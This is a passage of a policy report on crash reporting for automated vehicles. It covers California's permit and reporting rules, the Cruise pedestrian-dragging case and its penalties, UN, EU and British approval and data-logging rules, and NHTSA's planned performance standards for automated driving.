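Level 2 would be much harder because some manufacturers can't tell how far their customers drive with the system on, and those that can would still miss some crashes and face the takeover problem. Starting with ADS fleets would therefore make sense. It would let outsiders see how often other robotaxi companies' cars crash per mile, which they can't do now, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

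## California: driving permits, the Cruise crash and the state's reporting rules

California collects the mileage figures that NHTSA declined to ask for. It can do this because a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run automated cars on public roads, and the permit comes with reporting duties. A robotaxi company that ignores those duties can lose the right to operate in the state, which is a much bigger threat than most fines.

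### Who grants which permit

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver in the seat, driverless testing, and deployment (use outside a test programme). Companies must go through these stages in order. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with ordinary-sized vehicles must drive 50,000 test miles at each stage.

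Driving 50,000 miles is too little to show that a car is safe. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, people would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance. A fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a one-in-three chance of finishing without a crash. The department therefore also wants a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

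The California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates companies that carry paying passengers and collects its own data. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bars companies from charging for rides in test vehicles. To run a paid driverless service, a company needs both a deployment permit from the DMV and permission from the commission. The DMV's 2026 rules left the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

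Before those rules, companies testing in California sent the department a collision form within ten days of any crash that caused injury or property damage, however slight. They marked whether the car was in autonomous or conventional mode, recorded what each vehicle was doing before the collision, and described the crash in a narrative. Once a year they also reported disengagements, which occur when the automation switches off or a human takes over.

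### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 mph.

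Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. The maneuver was an attempt at the safe stop that Level 4 requires, but the car should have stayed still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

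Cruise met several authorities by video call the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives meant the video to show the dragging and didn't mention it aloud, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

The Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw at the meeting ended at the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. Cruise described the crash to the Public Utilities Commission by phone on October 3 but left out the dragging, and the commission didn't receive the full video until October 19.

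Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA both left out the dragging. A bad connection can't explain those omissions, so they are harder to excuse. The consequences unfolded over more than a year.

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 24, 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Immediate suspension of both driverless permits |
| November 2023 | NHTSA | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision |
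| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 14, 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

In the criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the agreement for three years. The three payments come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension and never restarted it, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

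### How an accurate crash description can mislead

Cruise could have truthfully reported only that another car hit a pedestrian, that she landed in front of its robotaxi, and that the robotaxi braked hard but struck her. A regulator reading that report would probably conclude that a human driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had done about as well as it could. Most people would end their description of a crash at the impact, but the most important evidence of a defect came afterward, when the robotaxi dragged her while trying to pull over.

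Crash forms encourage this because their coded fields mostly cover the lead-up to the impact. The current federal form has no field for what the car did afterwards. The damage and injury fields wouldn't reveal the dragging either, since an impact alone can also cause serious injuries. The dragging would be clear only from the narrative, if the company chose to include it.

It would help to add fields for whether the vehicle moved after the first impact, how far it went, and whether the software or a person moved it. A company could still lie, but it would have to enter something false rather than just leave out what happened after the impact. The fields would matter most for driverless cars, because a human driver normally gets out to look after a collision, while a driverless car has only its sensors and remote staff.

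California's revised rules leave a similar gap. They require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision but set no minimum for the time after it. A recorder that met only this requirement could have missed the dragging. However, the department can ask for any other safety-related information, and companies' safety cases must cover how they respond after a crash.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also gives the department clearer grounds to act against misleading reports. The department can suspend a permit if a company submits incorrect or misleading information, including in its routine data, and can do so immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its automation.

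### Why disengagement counts were a poor measure

The state approved the revised rules on April 28, 2026, after a year of consultation. They abolished the annual disengagement reports, which journalists had often used to rank companies by how many miles their cars drove between disengagements. But Lin and colleagues point out that the department described the reports as records of individual companies' activity.

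Suppose two companies test the same software over 100,000 miles of the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever a pedestrian steps toward the kerb, and reports 50 disengagements. The other tells its drivers to wait until the car is clearly failing to react, and reports 5. The second company reports fewer disengagements only because it takes more risks with pedestrians. A public ranking based on these numbers would place it higher, which gives companies a reason to tell their drivers to intervene later.

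Companies could also improve their numbers by choosing easier routes, or by doing their hardest testing in another state, where it didn't count. The reports also provided little information about the most advanced cars, because a driverless car has no test driver to take over.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports and proposed reporting system failures instead, and the department agreed.

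### What companies now report

The new reports differ according to the type of permit and, after deployment, the automation level.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployed Level 3 | Deployed Level 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| System failures leading to a human takeover | Monthly | No | Quarterly | No |
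| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | No | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No | No |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |

The new testing reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on approval, that date was August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles were due on September 30.

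**System failures** are malfunctions that keep the automation from driving reliably. A company must report each one that leads the test driver to take over, even if a simulation shows that the car wouldn't have crashed, so it can't use simulations to lower its count. But if the software is working normally and starts to pull the car out in front of a cyclist, it's unclear whether this counts as a malfunction. The company might therefore not report a takeover that prevented a serious crash, which is the kind of takeover a regulator would most want to know about.

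**Immobilisations** happen when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. Companies report how long the car was stuck, how they moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. They also report whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. Unlike the federal reports on Tesla's robotaxis, California's reports should show how often remote drivers had to move a stuck car, even when there was no crash.

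**Hard braking** means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. Companies report what the software identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". A cluster of those entries would suggest that the cars were braking for things that weren't there. The rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so the reports will miss the slow city streets where many of Waymo's crashes happen. Reporting also stops once a car is deployed, when it is likely to be driving far more.

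Mileage is the most useful addition for comparing companies, because it allows every permit holder's crashes to be measured against the miles it drove. Companies that are testing vehicles must list the miles for each vehicle and separate driverless testing from testing with a driver. They don't have to break the miles down by road type or time of day, so comparisons will still be rough.

Companies now report collisions by sending the department the full federal report, including the confidential parts that NHTSA has to withhold from states. California still requires a report when a company has had no collisions, a requirement NHTSA has dropped.

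The department's claim that the new rules expand collision reporting is only partly true. Companies used to have to report any test vehicle crash that caused damage, but the state now uses the federal thresholds, which leave out some minor crashes.

Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. State records could therefore include events that are missing from federal crash reports, such as robotaxis driving past stopped school buses.

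### Heavy trucks

California used to ban automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Companies can now test and deploy them, but must drive them 500,000 miles at each testing stage, ten times the requirement for cars. Up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the company provides the data California would have required, including federal crash reports and records of system failures and hard braking.

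This lets a company use its experience on Texas highways but not hide what went wrong there. The department will have to judge whether the roads and weather were similar enough for the miles to count.

Automated trucks must also keep off local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the street is on a direct route between places such as depots and charging stations. They still may not carry some loads, including oversize ones and bulk liquids in tankers.

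### Why Tesla's Level 2 cars fall outside the rules

California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without a person controlling or monitoring it and that meets, or aims to meet, the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. This excludes Level 2 systems, so a company selling one doesn't need an autonomous vehicle permit and doesn't have to send the department crash reports or mileage.

For years Tesla has held a permit for testing with a driver but has reported very little driving under it, including 12.2 miles for 2019. It told the department that Full Self-Driving was a Level 2 system, so its customers' driving didn't count as testing. The department accepted this at first. In January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, partly because of videos showing dangerous driving, but it didn't go on to require a permit for customers' cars.

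The department instead pursued Tesla over its advertising, accusing the company in July 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid a suspension.

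The case may have made drivers less likely to trust the system too much, but it gave the department no crash data. The reporting rules still don't cover Tesla's rides in San Francisco as long as the system counts as Level 2.

The revised rules make it a little easier for the department to challenge a company's classification. A car can count as an autonomous test vehicle even if a person inside is supervising it, and the department can consider demonstrations, news reports and other regulators' findings when deciding whether a vehicle is covered. The words "designed with the goal" could help the department argue that a supervised system is a prototype, though they don't settle the dispute over design intent described earlier.

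### The freeway ban on Waymo

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

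According to Waymo, none of these events was reportable under the General Order. Most of California's new reports wouldn't have covered them either. Waymo doesn't have to file hard-braking reports for its deployed cars, and a car that drives through a closure isn't immobilised, so it wouldn't require an immobilisation report. A police notice could have recorded the events if officers issued one.

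Waymo's low crash rate wasn't a strong argument against the ban because it doesn't cover freeways. Driving into a closure is also dangerous even if nobody is in the way. Waiting for a crash would have meant waiting until a car hit a road worker or an officer standing in the lane.

The ban was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension. The revised rules let the department restrict a permit by road type, area, weather, hours or fleet size. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the department had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The department can now order such a reduction. If a regulator's only formal penalty is to shut a company down, it may hesitate to act on a few alarming incidents without injuries, so smaller penalties should make such incidents more useful as evidence.

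### The conflict between federal and state reporting

A robotaxi company that has a serious crash in San Francisco must report it to NHTSA and then send the same information to the state in a different file format. It may also have to send data to the Public Utilities Commission. Carmakers complain that they will have to track dozens of definitions and deadlines if other states add their own rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has made its support for a national database conditional on ending state reporting rules.

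In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA accepts that some states' requirements duplicate or add to its own, and calls replacing "an onerous patchwork of State laws" a key principle of its policy. But it isn't inclined to change the federal requirements to avoid conflicts with state ones. Instead, it encourages states to match their rules to the federal ones where the two overlap.

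California has largely adopted the federal report for crashes in place of its own proposed wording. It also removed some proposed equipment requirements after companies objected that vehicle design is NHTSA's responsibility. It argues that it still needs separate reports on mileage, system failures and immobilised cars to help it decide whether each company may continue to operate. NHTSA doesn't license operators, so it has less need for such routine reports.

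California has the better argument on the additional data, because its mileage reports can't duplicate ones that NHTSA refuses to collect. The industry's worry about many different formats is still reasonable. If ten states each chose their own threshold for hard braking, companies would have a lot of extra work and nobody could combine the results. NHTSA could prevent much of this by setting common definitions, even for data it doesn't want to collect.

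Even if NHTSA rescinds the General Order, companies with California permits must keep reporting crashes to the state under the June 2025 version. If NHTSA revises the order instead, the new version applies to deployed vehicles, but the testing rules still refer to the old one. A company with both testing and deployment permits could then have to apply two sets of crash-reporting thresholds in California alone.

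## United Nations, European Union and British rules: reporting as a condition of approval

California attaches reporting duties to a company's permit to operate, while type approval attaches similar duties to permission to sell a system. The manufacturer has to tell the approval authority what kind of system it has built and where it is meant to work, so the authority has this information before any crash happens.

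Many of these rules come from a forum hosted by UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Under a 1958 agreement, one country's authority grants an approval and the other countries applying the regulation accept it. A car approved in Germany may therefore crash in Italy, so the two authorities need a way to share what they learn.

### The rules already in force

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways. It has been in force since January 22, 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The driver must be belted in and available to take over. The road must have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The approval documents describe the operational design domain, including speed, road type and country.

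Its reporting duty is vague. Manufacturers must monitor incidents caused by the engaged system and report "critical incidents", such as a collision with another road user, to the approval authorities. There is no deadline or injury threshold, and the English sentence is incomplete, ending with the words "when critical incidents".

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is much more precise. It covers driver control assistance systems, the UN counterpart of Level 2, and has been in force since September 2024. A manufacturer that becomes aware of a serious crash must notify the approval authority "as soon as practical", though the first notice can give little more than the place, time and type of crash. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system contributed. If it probably did, the manufacturer also reports any design changes it intends to make, and the authority tells the other approval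 authorities about any necessary remedy.

The European Union has its own rules for vehicles that need no driver while the system is on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers robotaxis and other vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The table compares its original reporting rules with those in the two UN regulations.

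| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation level | 3 | 2 | In effect, 4 |
| Deadline for a serious crash | None stated | As soon as practical | Without delay |
| Injury threshold | None stated | Someone needs medical assistance | Someone needs medical assistance |
| Air bag threshold | None stated | Deployment in the vehicle with the system | Deployment in any vehicle involved |
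| Damage threshold | None stated | Damage alone doesn't count | "A certain threshold", with no figure |
| State of the system | Engaged | On at the crash or in the previous 5 seconds | Engaged at the crash |
| Routine report | None stated | At least once a year | Once a year |

American carmakers wanted NHTSA to copy the five-second window in Regulation 171. The window covers more crashes than it appears to, because a system counts as "on" even in a stand-by mode in which it isn't steering or controlling speed. If a driver overrides the steering and the system drops into stand-by, a crash 20 seconds later can still count. A report that a system was "on" therefore doesn't establish that it was steering or controlling speed.

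Regulation 171 partly addresses the complaint that some manufacturers don't look for crashes. It requires manufacturers to run a monitoring programme that collects, "to the extent feasible", evidence of how safely the system performs in use. A company that gathered driving data but left out crashes, as Ford did with BlueCruise, would find that choice harder to defend. The duty to notify still covers only crashes the manufacturer knows about.

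### Yearly reports and events without a crash

The yearly report under Regulation 171 contains the exposure data that NHTSA has declined to collect. Manufacturers must give the number of vehicles with the system and the total distance driven in active mode and in passive mode, when the system is on stand-by but ready to assist. If a manufacturer reported 12 serious crashes and 60 million kilometres driven in active mode, the authority could calculate a rate of 0.2 crashes per million kilometres. That rate would be too high if some of the crashes happened on stand-by and too low if the manufacturer had missed some, so comparing companies would still be risky. Comparing one company's system before and after a software change should work better, and the report has to distinguish between versions if a significant change affects the figures.

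Manufacturers must also count how often the car responded to an unavailable driver, a procedure that ends with the car stopping if the driver keeps ignoring warnings. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA had to infer inattention from what drivers failed to do before a crash. A rise in these responses per kilometre would be an earlier sign of inattention, though the count would not include drivers who responded to each warning and then went back to their phones.

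The EU rules cover more kinds of non-crash events. The yearly report gives rates, per hour or per kilometre, for events such as operation outside the design domain, failures to reach a safe stop, misuse, tampering and communication faults. The manufacturer must report some of these events, including the first two, within one month if it needs to fix the problem. A manufacturer would probably have to report an event like the Waymo cars' entry into a freeway construction closure, if the closure lay outside the design domain.

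Two design rules also prevent some of the confusion found in American reports. A vehicle that can switch between a human driver and full automation may do so only at a standstill, so nobody can take control two seconds before impact. A remote operator may not drive the car, but after an emergency stop can ask the system to drive it at up to 6 km/h. In some of Tesla's crashes, a remote employee was driving, which this rule would prohibit.

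### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN forum approved a regulation covering automated driving systems in general. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for such systems. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30. If no more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be legally adopted and take effect the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a country can give notice that it won't apply the regulation yet.

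According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. In-service reports therefore matter more than they do for a headlamp, which an authority can test fairly completely beforehand. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of a framework in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

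According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the regulation also separates features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. The American form lacks this distinction, which corresponds roughly to the one between Level 3 and Levels 4 and 5.

A parallel text under a 1998 agreement is open to countries that use self-certification, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of such a text into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. UN approval therefore hasn't changed what American companies must report.

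### A log of who was driving

Regulation 157 requires every car with automated lane keeping to carry a data storage system for automated driving. The lane keeping system can't be activated unless this recorder is working. The recorder logs each activation, each deactivation along with how the driver caused it, and each request to take over along with the reason for it. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Every entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use.

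Suppose a car hits a stationary lorry on a motorway. The driver says the car was driving itself, and the manufacturer says the driver was in control. The log contains these entries.

| Time before impact | Entry | Who was driving from then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes 30 seconds | System activated | System |
| 16 seconds | Takeover request, unplanned event | System |
| 6 seconds | System deactivated by steering override | Driver |
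| 0 seconds | Collision detected | Driver |

The system was driving 30 seconds before impact and the driver was driving 2 seconds before, so each side is partly right. The recorder's clock only has to be accurate to within a second. Even if the override and collision times were each off by a second in opposite directions, the two events would still be at least four seconds apart. If the log had put the override two seconds before impact, it would show the order of events but not reliably who was driving at that moment.

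Investigators can read the last 30 seconds of the log through the car's standard diagnostic port, along with data from the ordinary crash recorder. The activation in this example is too old to appear in that extract, but the takeover request shows that the system must have been on. If nothing happened in those 30 seconds, the extract must include the most recent activation or deactivation from the same drive. Some countries may require dates and clock times to be removed for privacy. The extract then shows only how long before the crash each event happened, which would be enough in this example.

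An American manufacturer would correctly report this crash as ADS, because the system was on within NHTSA's 30-second window. Whether Regulation 157 requires a report is less clear, since the system was no longer engaged. The log also can't show who was at fault. The driver took ten seconds to respond and might have been inattentive, or the system might have detected the lorry far too late. Deciding between these explanations would require sensor data, which the Regulation 157 log doesn't include.

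According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that the recorder is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automation was in control, so liability is not its main purpose. The British government has since commissioned advice on what the next version should record. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the aim as a set of data that serves both safety monitoring and incident investigation.

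American rules, by contrast, don't require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder, but they specify what a recorder must capture if the car has one, such as speed, braking and seat belt use. None of the required items shows whether a Level 2 system or an ADS was on. The traditional recording covers the 5 seconds before a crash, which in this example would begin just after the driver took over. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a 20-second recording for future vehicles. That recording would start before the takeover request, but it would show only that the car slowed down, not whether the driver or the system had braked.

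UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets a separate standard for ordinary crash recorders, which the automation log supplements. Regulation 171 has no chapter requiring such a log for Level 2 systems. This gap is odd because disputes about who or what was in control are most common at Level 2.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if it has a feature that is designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle that needs constant supervision therefore fails the test, even if it drives well.

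Unlike J3016, the British test also requires the system to be capable of doing the driving, so the government could conclude from crash evidence that a vehicle no longer qualifies as self-driving. The Act's safety principles must be designed to achieve a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver used in the Waymo studies.

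The government's authorisation must identify the self-driving features and state whether each one needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. It also specifies where and in what circumstances each feature may operate. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged. Whether someone has committed a driving offence can therefore depend on the time of a takeover, and a log accurate only to the nearest second or so might not always be precise enough.

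The Act lets ministers require companies to collect and share information, and gives regulators the power to demand it. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for statutory inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. Companies may be more candid with an inspector who isn't trying to establish liability, although inspectors can also compel people to provide evidence.

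Most of this depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to offer permits for small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the main regulations on authorisation and reporting were in place by December 2026. Unlike the American rules, the Act doesn't list crash thresholds and deadlines, so its value to analysts will depend on the regulations made under it.

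### How far approval settles the automation level

Type approval largely solves the problem of identifying which automation level a vehicle is *equipped* with. The authority has examined the system and recorded its class, so police officers and crash analysts don't have to work it out from a brand name.

An approval doesn't show which system was in use at the time of a crash. A car may have both a Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157 and a Level 2 system approved under Regulation 171. When the Level 3 system switches off, Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to another mode that continues to steer or control speed. This prevents some mode confusion, but the driver can still turn on the Level 2 system a moment later. The automation log doesn't have to record that the Level 2 system was turned on, so an investigator might see only that the Level 3 system had switched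 off. A Level 2 system also sometimes provides only steering or only speed support, which UNECE treats as a temporary drop to Level 1.

Regulation 171 doesn't cover every Level 2 car. Manufacturers can get lane centring approved under an older steering regulation. Regulation 171 then doesn't apply to the lane centring, even if the car controls its speed at the same time, unless the manufacturer declares it part of a newer system. SAE International would call this combination of steering and speed control Level 2. Two manufacturers whose cars offer much the same assistance on the motorway could therefore have different reporting duties because they chose different regulations for approval.

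Prototypes are another exception, because a system under development usually has no type approval to consult. The authority that permits the tests has to determine the intended automation level, as California does.

Approval also can't determine how people use a system. A regulator that looks only at the class could miss that many customers treat a Level 2 system as a driver. UNECE acknowledges that people may supervise a better system less, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. Regulation 171 therefore requires the car to monitor and warn the driver, but it notes that current monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. Britain's Act addresses one cause of the problem by creating offences for marketing that could make people think driver assistance is self-driving.

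### What happens to the reports

Much of the information goes to the authority that granted the approval, which may not be in the country where the car crashed. During work on the new UN regulation, Switzerland asked whether authorities that merely accept an approval would also have certain powers. Britain's representative replied that only the granting authority would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Australia accepts UN rules under the 1958 agreement but doesn't issue type approvals. EU countries keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate on their roads, so the same approved robotaxi can face different local conditions.

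Regulators were still working on these gaps in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes an April proposal to make manufacturers report critical incidents to the granting authority, which would have 14 days to upload the information to a secure database called DETA. GlobalAutoRegs describes an earlier version, which carmakers' representatives presented in January, as covering only information about remedies. The difference matters because other countries would want to know about a cluster of incidents before anyone had decided on a remedy. A separate proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would give authorities at least 30 days' notice before the approval of a system that will operate in their countries.

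DETA, a database for authorities, had about 153,300 approvals from 23 of them, according to a status report on GlobalAutoRegs, with adaptations for Regulations 157 and 171 planned for early 2027. Neither the UN nor the EU reporting rules require publication of individual crash reports, so outsiders have nothing like NHTSA's monthly files. European authorities may well have better data than NHTSA on mileage and automation level, but European researchers can study American crashes far more easily than those in their own countries.

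The fleets have also been small. Only a few manufacturers, including Mercedes-Benz and BMW, have offered Level 3 systems under Regulation 157. If 5,000 cars each drove 2,000 miles a year with such a system on, they would cover 10 million miles. At the hypothetical highway rate from the earlier Tesla example, 0.2 crashes per million miles, they would have about two crashes a year. An authority could learn a good deal from investigating both, but two crashes would be too few to show whether the system was safer than a human driver. The number of vehicles with automated parking could grow faster. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), an EU amendment that took effect in March 2026 removed the limits on how many such vehicles manufacturers can get approved. But parking crashes would provide little evidence about driving on open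 roads.

It is unconfirmed whether any authority has yet changed or withdrawn an approval because of an in-service report. In the United States, crash reports have led to published investigations and recalls.

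## US safety standards for automated driving: what the crash data can support

American crash reports have helped NHTSA open investigations and press for recalls, but they haven't yet led to a federal standard for how an automated car must drive. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover equipment and physical performance, such as brakes, lights and occupant protection, so a robotaxi could meet all of them and still drive past a stopped school bus.

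Under federal law, a standard must meet a need for motor vehicle safety, be practicable and use objective terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the test procedures must also be objective and let a manufacturer make sure that its vehicle complies. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a standard can't depend on an inspector's opinion of the driving. "The car must behave safely near emergency vehicles" would therefore fail, but "The car must stop at least 30 feet short of a fire engine parked across its lane" could work if NHTSA also specified the fire engine, the lighting and the speed.

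In a recall case, NHTSA can argue from a set of past crashes that the risk was unreasonable, without defining exactly how a good car would have behaved. To set a standard, it has to define that behavior in advance for every manufacturer. Crash reports can suggest what to test, but they don't provide a test procedure or a passing threshold.

### Turning emergency-scene failures into a test

In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The Autopilot investigation began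 five years earlier after similar incidents.

To write a standard, NHTSA would first have to define the recurring scenario narrowly. Driving into an emergency scene is a different problem from obstructing one, and a car that stops whenever it detects flashing lights might solve the first problem but worsen the second. General Order reports can help with the first problem if the car hits something. They no longer record lighting conditions, which would be useful because most of the original Autopilot crashes happened after dark, but the time of the crash is a rough substitute.

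The next step is to form a hypothesis about the cause. Suppose a robotaxi drives between two cones and runs over a fire hose. The software may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them and planned a route through the gap. Investigators would usually need video and logs to tell which happened. After Morrison's letter, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke, an explanation specific enough for engineers to test.

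A repeatable test might use a closed track at night, with a mock fire engine across the lane, its lights flashing, and a row of cones at a fixed distance. The car would approach at 35 mph. Smoke would be harder to include because wind changes its density, so two laboratories could get different results from the same car. NHTSA is researching ways around such problems, including simulation and augmented reality that mixes virtual objects with real ones, according to its March report to Congress (NHTSA (2026)). The test would also have to fit the vehicle's operational design domain, so a shuttle that never exceeds 25 mph would not be tested at 35 mph.

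If the test layout never changes, a manufacturer can tune its software to that one fire engine and those cones. NHTSA could vary the angle and spacing within published ranges, but manufacturers would then be less certain of passing.

To set the pass threshold, NHTSA would have to choose a stopping distance and a number of test runs. At 35 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at half the acceleration of gravity needs about 108 feet to stop, so it has to recognise the scene from nearly 140 feet away to stop 30 feet short of the fire engine. A car that fails 10% of the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing 20 runs in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 consecutive passes, which is much easier in a simulation than on a track. Crash reports can't determine how strict the threshold should be, because that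 depends on what the technology can do and how much risk the agency will accept.

Finally, NHTSA would check whether the standard worked. Suppose driverless cars entered emergency scenes 12 times in 40 million miles the year before it took effect, and 15 times in 100 million miles the year after. The rate would have halved, from 0.30 to 0.15 per million miles, even though the count rose. But by the method used earlier for Waymo, the 95% confidence interval for the change in rate would run from 77% lower to 7% higher, so the improvement could be due to chance. NHTSA couldn't make this comparison with data from the current General Order, which doesn't require companies to report mileage or events without a crash.

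This test suits a Level 4 car. For a Level 3 car, NHTSA would also need to test whether the takeover request comes early enough, and for a Level 2 car, whether the system keeps the driver watching the road.

### Rules for behaviour on the road

On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to lead to one or more new FMVSS. The project appears in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, as "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies" (things an automated car must be able to do) and objective, repeatable tests for them. It also plans metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. Tracking outcomes is the final check in the emergency-scene example, and it would be difficult without mileage data.

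The project is at an early stage. NHTSA scheduled an advance notice for October 2026 to ask for comments before it proposes any text, but whether the notice had appeared by December is unconfirmed. Morrison wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). New standards normally take effect between 180 days and a year after NHTSA issues them, so a rule issued in late 2028 might not apply until the middle of 2029. In December 2020, NHTSA used its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) to ask for comments on how to define and assess the safety of these systems, but it still has no safety standard for them.

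Much of the evidence behind the 2026 push concerns events that weren't crashes. These include the school-bus incidents described earlier and cases where Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed, which led the company to recall thousands of cars. In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building, according to local media.

These events are good evidence that the cars lack certain skills, and using that evidence is better than waiting for someone to get hurt. They are weaker evidence of how often the failures happen. Morrison's letter named no companies or incidents, so outsiders can't count the failures, and videos probably over-represent busy city centres and the best-known fleets. Regular reports of such events, like those California now requires on immobilised cars, would give NHTSA a better basis for setting thresholds.

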